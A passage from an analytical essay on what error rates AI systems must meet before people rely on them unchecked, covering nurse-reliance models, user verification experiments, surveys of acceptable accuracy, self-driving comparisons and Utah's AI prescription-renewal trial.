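Tajima also analyses a version that includes the nurse's errors. If q is the nurse's accuracy when overruling the AI and R is reliance, the error rate becomes R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − q). Including these errors changes little for novices on complex tasks, because novices seldom overrule the AI there. Even if they are right only 60% of the time when they do, the required AI accuracy rises only from 89.4% to 91.7%. The change matters much more for experienced nurses on simple tasks, who would overrule even a perfect AI 43% of the time. If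 they are right in 80% of those cases, the error rate cannot fall below 8.6%. If they are right in 70% or fewer, no AI is accurate enough to meet the 10% target.

The main model is too strict in one respect, because nurses in it follow wrong recommendations as readily as right ones. Tajima cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. If nurses accepted wrong recommendations only half as often as in the main model, the accuracy needed to keep a novice's errors on complex tasks below 20% would fall from 77.9% to 51.6%.

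Tajima's estimate that language models are right on 50% to 70% of complex clinical tasks comes from papers published in 2024 and is out of date. The accuracy thresholds don't depend on that estimate, but they do depend on the target error rate. An error rate of 10% would be unacceptable for most decisions that could injure a patient, and the break-even rate for a child's dose was about 0.1%. In Tajima's main model, a novice nurse on a complex task would need an AI that was right about 99.9% of the time to reach that rate. The nurse would overrule fewer than 3% of the AI's wrong answers, so the AI would have to be almost exactly as accurate as if no nurse were checking it.

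## Experiments with language models: whether people check the right answers

Someone who checks four AI answers in ten will find more errors by picking the doubtful ones than by picking at random. Applying a threshold to each answer therefore depends on people being able to tell which answers are doubtful. In experiments with chatbots, people check wrong answers at best somewhat more often than right ones, and many check everything or nothing. These experiments test whether people can tell a single system's right answers from its wrong ones, whereas older research on alarms and aids mostly compared systems of different reliability.

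### What the model knows and what the user sees

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. These probabilities give some indication of which answers are wrong, but users don't normally see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. They chose questions on which the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini ranged from low to nearly certain. They showed 301 people these questions with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

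When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference between the model's confidence and the user's, and "discrimination gap" for the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination matters more for deciding what to check, because a user who overrates every answer equally can still check the ones they trust least.

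Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People who check the answers they doubt will therefore tend to check short answers and accept long ones unchecked.

Part of the problem is the wording of the explanations, which developers can change. In a second set of experiments, the explanations opened with language expressing low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when that language matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. The models are old, and they were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Still, the models' probabilities contained useful information about their errors that their ordinary explanations left out.

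### Some people always check and others never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions each, along with a chatbot's answer and a web search button below it. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six. A browser extension recorded which websites the participants opened. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

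Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites (sites other than chatbots and AI summaries) on all six questions, and 63 never opened one. Only 54, or 27%, checked just some of the answers this way. Yet when asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong.

People were not detectably more or less likely to open an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimate is imprecise. The odds of checking a wrong answer could have been anywhere from about 40% lower to 60% higher than the odds of checking a right one. Trust in chatbots mattered far more. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary website. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust that people had before the experiment, but they measured it after the questions, so participants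 who had just caught several of the chatbot's errors may have reported less trust.

People who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot rejected more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

Opening more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. This may be because the researchers wrote most of the questions to exploit conflicts between sources, so a search could turn up a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. People who more often consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them. Their higher accuracy may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

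Half the participants had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants with a neutral chatbot, but the friendly tone had no significant effect on whether they checked.

### Showing people where the model is unsure

If people can't tell which answers are doubtful, the software could flag them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on individual words.

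People shown the whole-answer score said they had searched the web for 40% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. People shown the diagram searched for 16% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones, according to the logs. The highlighted words made no significant difference to which answers people checked, and people without a display did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

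The whole-answer score may have contributed little to the 11-point difference reported for it. In the raw figures, people without a display reported searching on 48% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones, compared with 38% and 53% for those who saw the score. The score seems mainly to have reduced searching on right answers. People who saw it also said they used the answer's own links more often when the answer was right (65%) than when it was wrong (51%), which partly offsets their tendency to search more on wrong answers.

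People who saw the diagram searched on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those without a display, and they also clicked fewer links. Some of this reduction was sensible, because the searches they skipped were mostly on right answers. But Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

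None of the displays made people more accurate, and every group got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. One likely reason is that the scores came from the model itself and were often too confident. According to *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, models' confidence judgments are about as accurate as people's, and both models and people tend to be overconfident. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, GPT-4o's stated confidence differed by at most 5.4% between its right and wrong answers. If scores are nearly the same for all answers, displaying them can't help people find the errors.

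### What this much selectivity is worth

The search rates from the display study allow a rough estimate of how much selective checking helps. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong, checking a wrong answer always finds the error, checking never makes a right answer wrong, and people remain as selective as they were when half the answers were wrong. The table compares their checking with the same number of random checks.

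| Which answers people check | Answers checked | Residual error rate | Error rate among unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of wrong and 40% of right (whole-answer score) | 4,011 | 0.49% | 0.82% |
| The same number at random | 4,011 | 0.60% | 1% |
| 34% of wrong and 16% of right (diagram) | 1,618 | 0.66% | 0.79% |
| The same number at random | 1,618 | 0.84% | 1% |

With the whole-answer score, selective checking leaves 49 errors instead of 60. People checking at random would have to check 5,100 answers to find as many errors, so checking selectively saves about 1,100 checks. At $2 a check, that saves about 22 cents per answer.

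People's selectivity rarely changes the decision about whether to check, however. The answers they chose to check had an error rate of 1.27%, and those they skipped had one of 0.82%. Selective checking is the best policy only if the break-even error rate is between those two figures. If it is lower, checking everything is better, and if it is higher, checking nothing is better. With the diagram, the range is wider, from 0.79% to 2.1%.

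This selectivity is far too weak for a court citation or a child's dose, where the break-even error rate is about 0.1%. To reduce the error rate among unchecked answers to 0.1% while still checking 40% of the right answers, people would have to check 94% of the wrong ones.

Assuming a perfect check is also very generous. People who saw the whole-answer score rejected 45% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. If they treated the 10,000 answers the same way, they would correct 45 errors and introduce about 2,300. People who rarely met an error would presumably reject fewer right answers, but they would have to reject no more than about 0.5% of them for the review to do no harm.

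### Source text and explanations as checking aids

Improving how people check answers might help more than improving which answers they choose to check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had apparently extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third group had a language model's explanation of the answer.

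The three groups had similar overall accuracy (86%, 83% and 81%, differences that were not statistically significant), but they made very different kinds of mistakes. The catch rates and rejection rates in the table were calculated from each group's accuracy, the share of answers it accepted, and the 30% error rate. The last column applies these rates to a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

| Checking aid | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted answers |
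|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% | 0.29% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% | 0.23% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% | 0.61% |

People with the explanation worked fastest and missed most of the errors. They were about as confident in their judgements as the other groups, so they didn't realise they were missing more. The groups differed in how often they accepted answers mainly for lists and summaries, and only slightly for simple facts such as a location.

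The best aid depends on how much it costs to redo rejected answers. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $30 an hour, someone can redo a rejected answer correctly for $2, and the AI is wrong 1% of the time. Not checking is then cheapest if an error costs less than about $64. Giving reviewers the explanation is cheapest between $64 and about $86, and giving them the passages is cheapest above that. If redoing an answer cost $4, giving them the full article would become the best choice for errors costing between about $140 and $230, because people with the passages rejected so many right answers.

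Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. An explanation from a model prompted to look for mistakes might have worked better.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. The experiment, with 308 participants, varied whether an answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a reader can spot without knowing the subject,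 but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

Sometimes people have no source to check an AI answer against. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) simulated this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by giving high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

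| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. It was 44% among those who saw a one-sided argument and 41% among those who saw arguments on both sides. The one-sided argument led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but also many more right ones.

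Showing people arguments for and against an answer seems to work best, but each group had only 25 people, and the difference between accepting 47% and 54% of wrong answers is about what one would expect from chance. Even a real difference of that size wouldn't help much at low error rates. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, about 0.7% of the answers people accepted would be wrong, compared with 0.9% with no explanation. The passages in the extraction experiment brought the rate down to 0.23% because they let people compare the answer with the evidence.

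### Labels and warnings

Adding a label or a warning to an answer costs companies much less than supplying the right passage. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested several labels with 5,151 American users of AI. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers had a confidence label or percentage, some listed sources, and some had neither. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

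People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If one person rated a right answer and another rated a wrong one, the right answer would get the higher rating about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

The type of label made hardly any difference, and no two types differed significantly in perceived accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. The confidence level on the label had a small effect. People rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, so the label affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers had put both high and low labels on right and wrong answers. In real use, labels would move people slightly in the right direction if they were usually correct, and would mislead them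 by a similar amount if they were badly calibrated.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that they disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right, others as the share of the answer that is right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. For that user, a "high confidence" label would discourage checking even if the score was barely above average.

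General warnings do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on chatbots that answer on behalf of an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. The review found few studies of such chatbots in real use, so most of its evidence comes from similar tasks. In one trial it cites, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and improved their detection of errors in three kinds of task. For example, a travel chatbot could carry a notice that it often gets refund deadlines wrong, so that customers know to look them up.

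Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most studies record whether people relied on an answer, but few record whether they doubted or checked it. None of the studies they reviewed varied the subject to see whether people are more careful with risky subjects. Warren and colleagues did vary the subject, and found that people rated medical answers as less accurate than the others but were no better at telling right from wrong in medicine than in gardening or physics. People therefore seem to be more suspicious of answers on risky subjects, whether those answers are right or wrong.

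An error rate measured on the model alone can also be far lower than the error rate of people using the model. In a trial that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, 1,298 members of the public tried to identify medical conditions from written scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources.

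### How far the results carry over

Between 50% and 70% of the answers in these experiments were right, far below the accuracy of a good current model on routine questions. People have reason to be suspicious when every second or third answer is wrong. If errors were rarer, they would probably check less and reject fewer right answers. They would probably also miss a larger share of the wrong ones, if they behave like people searching X-rays. Nobody has shown whether they would become worse at choosing which answers to check.

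The stakes were low too. Yazan and colleagues paid 10 pence per question on top of an hourly rate, and participants lost nothing else by answering wrongly. A lawyer who could be fined for a false citation would check more often. The extra checking would lower the residual error rate but might not make the lawyer better at choosing what to check.

The display study encouraged checking by putting a search panel next to the answer. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who appeared not to have opened the evidence, so their catch rates apply only to people who looked at it. In the browser study, most people who started the survey dropped out when asked to install the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

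Most participants were also laypeople judging unfamiliar subjects. In the exam study, among participants who saw no explanation, those who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. These groups were small, but experts in their own field would probably do better than most of the people in these experiments.

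The experiments are also limited by their models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, all much weaker than today's best. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to check. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions from an existing collection, choosing ones that chatbots had answered badly, but found that newer models could answer most of them. They wrote replacements about details on which sources conflict, and opening more websites did not help on those questions.

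A company can find out whether its staff check wrong answers more often than right ones by recording which answers they check and auditing a random sample of all answers, including unchecked ones. If staff checked 50% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones, their choices were no better than random. The audit has to be large, because at a 1% error rate it takes about 3,000 answers to find 30 errors, which is only enough to detect a big difference between the two checking rates.

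## Surveys: the error rates people say they would accept

Researchers can use a questionnaire to find out how accurate people think AI should be, whereas testing whether people check the right answers takes thousands of graded answers. Most respondents want AI to be more accurate at work than at home, and more accurate than the people who would otherwise do the job. When researchers ask for a number, the answers range from no errors at all to about 40% fewer errors than respondents would accept from a person.

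### At work and at home

Besanson and Todeschini surveyed adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in September 2024. Their main results come from 170 people who rated how important it was that their AI tools "provide accurate information or outputs", once for work and once for personal life.

| Importance of accuracy | At work | In personal life |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 24% | 9% |
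| Very or extremely important | 67% | 33% |
| At least moderately important | 95% | 71% |

Of the 32 people who gave the top rating to only one setting, 29 gave it to work. This fits the break-even formula if mistakes at work usually do more harm. But the ratings don't show what error rate people would accept. The survey did not define "accuracy", so "extremely important" could mean one error in 20 to one person and one in 10,000 to another. "Work" also covers tasks with very different stakes, such as surgery and drafting an internal memo.

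It is less clear why some people are stricter at work than at home. People who relied more on AI for their work were less likely to be stricter there. They may have grown comfortable with occasional errors, as Besanson and Todeschini suggest, or people who already tolerated errors may have been more willing to rely on AI. Those who called accuracy at work "extremely important" were more likely to be stricter there, but this is almost automatic, because that was the top rating and they could not rate accuracy in personal life any higher. Frequency of use at work, experience with AI and having a technical job were not significantly associated with the difference.

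More people expected a significant impact from losing AI apps in their personal life (34%) than from losing AI tools at work (15%). People therefore seem to demand less accuracy from the tools they would miss more. But the question about personal life mentioned navigation apps, so some respondents may have been thinking of maps rather than chatbots.

### What people say about checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed people about ChatGPT in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 participants who used language models, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said never.

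Some participants who always checked ChatGPT's answers thought it often made things up, and others wanted several sources to avoid a one-sided answer. A quarter of participants said checking depended on the consequences of an error. For example, they checked material for a university essay, but not simple facts or general knowledge. Others followed their "gut instinct" when an answer seemed strange. Few of those who never checked gave a reason, but one had thought ChatGPT was reputable and another assumed its information came from valid Google sources.

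One participant was more likely to check an answer when an error would matter more, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical. These criteria are close to the break-even rule but leave out the effort of checking. Another participant trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would be harmless and "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. ChatGPT does not become more accurate when a question is unimportant, so this person was describing the loss from an error.

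People do not reliably report their own checking. Some of those who said they verified everything also accepted ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. In the browser experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people described selective checking far more often than their browsing records showed it. Ryser and colleagues also showed participants an example of a hallucination, which a few said had shaken their trust, so their answers may sound more cautious than their habits.

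Larger surveys seem to find less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. The wording probably explains some of the difference. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey, 62% of participants left at least some answers unchecked.

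### How much better than a person

Legal Tech Monitor's *Key Takeaways from the Future of Professionals Report* (2025) summarises a Thomson Reuters survey of 2,275 professionals, 60% of them in law. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to such professionals. Of those surveyed, 91% said that computers should meet a higher standard of accuracy than humans, and 41% said that AI would have to be 100% accurate before they would consider relying on it without human review. No test could satisfy the 41%, because testing can't show that an error rate is exactly zero. Thomson Reuters reports that professionals' expectations became stricter between 2024 and 2025.

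Specialists also tend to compare AI with the best of their colleagues. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists in 2024, about 16% of those they invited. For an AI that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, compared with 63% in a similar survey from 2019. For an AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma, 38% of the 2024 group wanted that level of accuracy.

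The stricter demand for decision support is odd, because a dermatologist would still make the diagnosis. The bird identification study showed that an aid less accurate than its user can still help if the user can spot many of its mistakes. The dermatologists may doubt that they would spot an AI's mistakes, or worry about liability for following its advice.

In February 2022, after a new AI system misdiagnosed its first patient, a Danish hospital's radiology department asked its staff what error rates they would accept. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, report that 44 employees, including secretaries, would on average accept errors in 11.3% of human reports on knee arthritis but only 6.8% of AI reports. The AI had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, and people had rates of 10% to 14% on a similar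 task. The averages exclude one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate from the AI. Including that answer would raise the average for AI to 8.4%, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

The best recent survey is *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026), which sent questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden in 2025. The response rate was 45% among the physicians and 31% among the others. In one scenario, a nurse assessing patients with chest pain refers 84 of every 100 emergencies. Physicians wanted an AI to refer 95, and the general public wanted it to refer all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need referral, and both groups wanted the AI to refer no more than 50.

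A limit on missed cases also needs a limit on false alarms. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that an AI can avoid missing any serious disease by labeling everyone as sick, which would make it useless.

Even the physicians' limits would not justify acting on the AI's answers without checking them. Suppose 100 of 2,000 patients with chest pain have an emergency. An AI that exactly met those limits would miss 5 emergencies and correctly decline to refer 950 other patients, so about 0.5% of the people it didn't refer would need urgent care, well below the nurse's 2.4%. But if a missed emergency costs $100,000 and a $50 check by a doctor would catch every one, checking is worth the money whenever that rate is above 0.05%, so a doctor should still check the patients the AI doesn't refer.

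### Driving

The older surveys of driving show the same preference. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked about 1,000 people in South Korea and China whether they would accept various rates of traffic deaths. Some considered only human drivers and others only self-driving cars. The researchers compared the death rates that equal shares of each group would accept, and concluded that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

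The table compares these limits with the medical ones. The driving figures are the annual deaths per 100,000 people that half of respondents would accept.

| Respondents | Type of error | Actual human rate | Limit for people | Limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish physicians | Missed chest pain emergency | 16% | – | 5% |
| Swedish public | Missed chest pain emergency | 16% | – | 0% |
| Danish radiology staff | Wrong report on knee arthritis | 10–14% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
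| South Koreans | Traffic death | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | Traffic death | 18.8 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The actual road death rate in South Korea was more than eight times what half the respondents would accept from human drivers, and in China it was about 90 times. Yet people in both countries use the roads every day. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate the risk because they need the benefits of driving. A stated limit can therefore show what people wish for, but it doesn't predict the risk they will take when refusing it means giving up something they need.

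The gap also makes the Swedish result harder to interpret. People who want an AI to miss fewer emergencies than a nurse may be holding machines to a higher standard, or they may think that 16 missed emergencies in 100 is too many for anyone.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found a further reason for strict demands in the United States. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical respondent also believed that two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, so a car slightly safer than average would seem less safe than their own driving.

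Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. In a later experiment, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. When Shariff and colleagues told some participants that most people overrate themselves, those participants rated their own driving 12 percentile points lower. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not detectably less from self-driving cars.

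### When people have to choose

The preference for humans may shrink when people have to weigh it against other things they want. *Conjoint* studies ask people to rank or choose between options that differ in several ways. In one such study, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. They cared little whether a person or an AI read their scans or did the checking. Several still commented that medicine should not use AI at all.

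University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a similar study of 3,000 American adults in December 2024. The AI's accuracy influenced their choices more than any other feature, but a clinician's presence still made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). These choices were also hypothetical, but participants had to trade one feature for another.

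Stated acceptance still matters to anyone introducing a system, because people get no benefit from one they refuse to use. If 11% of all driving moved to cars that were 10% safer, accidents would fall by only about 1%. But public opinion is poor evidence of safety. Gallup finds that 58% of Americans think roads would be safest if all or most vehicles had human drivers, while 19% think they would be safest if all or most were driverless. Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* cites Waymo figures showing 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers have on the same roads.

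The error rate people would accept may also depend on who bears the risk. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites 2018 research in which pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer most from drivers' mistakes, viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

### Should machines have to make fewer errors than people?

The case against a stricter standard is that an injury is equally bad whoever causes it. Suppose an AI finds 900 of every 1,000 chest pain emergencies, with no more false alarms than the nurse. The Swedish physicians' limit would exclude it, even though the nurse would miss 60 more of those emergencies. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from the research organisation RAND that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect,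 would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Much of that gain depends on the cars improving faster once they are in wide use.

The number of errors an AI makes doesn't alone justify holding it to a stricter limit than people. An AI that sees a million patients and gets 1% wrong makes 10,000 errors, but so do 1,000 doctors who each see 1,000 patients and are wrong equally often. However, the AI's errors can all come at once. One Waymo car stopping alone on an ordinary day would hardly matter. But when a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than remote staff could respond, and several stopped at the same intersections, though nobody was hurt.

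The break-even formula can account for errors that occur together through the loss per error. Suppose a clinic can correct 50 wrong letters a week at $20 each, and each additional one costs $60 because patients act on it before it is corrected. Staff who make 40 errors a week cost the clinic $20 per error. An AI that makes as many errors per year, but all in one week, costs it about $59 per error, so the AI's break-even rate should be about a third of the staff's. However, a single correction can fix all the shared errors. Waymo has updated the software on its whole fleet after a few cars made a mistake, whereas retraining one driver does not improve the others.

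Another reason for strictness is that nobody may be answerable for a machine's mistake. Slotkin argues that people forgive errors by finding someone who could have acted differently, and that there is no such person when a machine errs. But a company can be responsible. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman about 20 feet after another driver had thrown her into its path, and Cruise left the dragging out of a report to regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and General Motors wound the company down. Where victims have no one to hold responsible, a rule on liability and compensation is a better remedy than a lower error rate, which would still leave the remaining victims with nothing.

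Machines also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) shows that people judge these more harshly. In scenes with two to four people, participants rated the AI's performance at 73 on average after a plausible miss and 51 after an implausible one. The harsher judgment is reasonable if an inexplicable mistake suggests that the system has other undiscovered faults. But that is a reason to test the system on more cases, and a system that passes those tests shouldn't also need a lower error rate just because its mistakes look strange.

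Unfamiliar mistakes can do more harm if existing safeguards miss them. A pharmacist who knows which drug names doctors confuse may not notice an error that no doctor would make. If the pharmacist catches 90% of doctors' errors but only 50% of an AI's, the AI must make one-fifth as many errors for patients to be equally safe. Liu and colleagues found that people demand a standard about this strict, but the standard here is based on a difference in catch rates, which a hospital can measure. If the catch rates are equal, there is no reason on these grounds to demand more of the AI.

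The right comparison also depends on who would otherwise do the work. A patient who can see an outstanding dermatologist tomorrow has good reason to want an AI that is at least as accurate. For someone facing a six-month wait, an AI as accurate as an average dermatologist could be safer, because a melanoma can spread in that time.

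## Field records: medical systems allowed to act without a human check

For a few narrow medical tasks, regulators already let an AI system act before a doctor checks its answer, or without any check. Utah is running a trial that could end with a chatbot renewing most prescriptions by itself. American clinics use a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, and European hospitals can use one that reports normal chest X-rays. The eye program had to reach accuracy goals fixed in advance. Utah's agreement lists what to measure but sets no maximum error rate for the chatbot.

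### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The chatbot belongs to Doctronic, a company that also sells video visits with doctors. The trial was the first in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so the state agreed not to enforce some of its rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

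The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it and it is on an approved list of about 190 drugs. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

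A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer the case to a physician.

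According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, because the list at the start of the trial included the diuretic chlorthalidone and three drugs that prevent blood clots. The same memo proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone have a recent blood test on file, and asks for current laboratory values before the system renews any of the other three.

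### Three phases and no pass mark

Physician review shrinks in stages:

| Phase | Who it covers | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed on |

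The agreement in the first row counts patients, as Healthesystems reports. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead gives the first 250 renewals of each drug class, and Drug Topics (2026) gives the first 250 requests. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a similar agreement with another company, Legion Health, does count the first 250 requests, which may explain some of the confusion.

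The approved list sorts drugs into at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews. If phase one instead covers 250 patients in total, the roughly 190 drugs average little more than one patient each, or a few if patients renew several drugs. Phase one could therefore end before a physician had reviewed any renewals of some riskier drugs. Even if no errors occurred among the 250 patients, that would show only that the overall error rate is below about 1.2%.

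The agreement names three benchmarks for phase one: the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical problem. It sets no number for any of them. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) added that "consistent safety must be demonstrated" before phase two, but it gave no figure either. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so the state could stop the trial if it disliked the results, but it has not committed to stopping at any particular error rate.

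Leaving out a numerical limit had some justification at first. Nobody knew how often physicians would disagree with the AI or with one another, and a limit set without that information might have stopped a good system or passed a bad one. That reason no longer applied once the first results were in, and the state could have used them to set a limit for phase two.

Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also submit a random selection of cases, and report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which [Doctronic] becomes aware". A patient who goes to hospital after a bad renewal may never tell Doctronic, so the company's reports could miss much of the harm. Checking hospital or insurance records for its patients would find more of it.

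### From 99.2% agreement to 91%

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose authors include the company's two founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in all but four cases (99.2%), but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Treatment plans can match more often than diagnoses because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. For example, two doctors might disagree about which virus a patient has but both advise rest.

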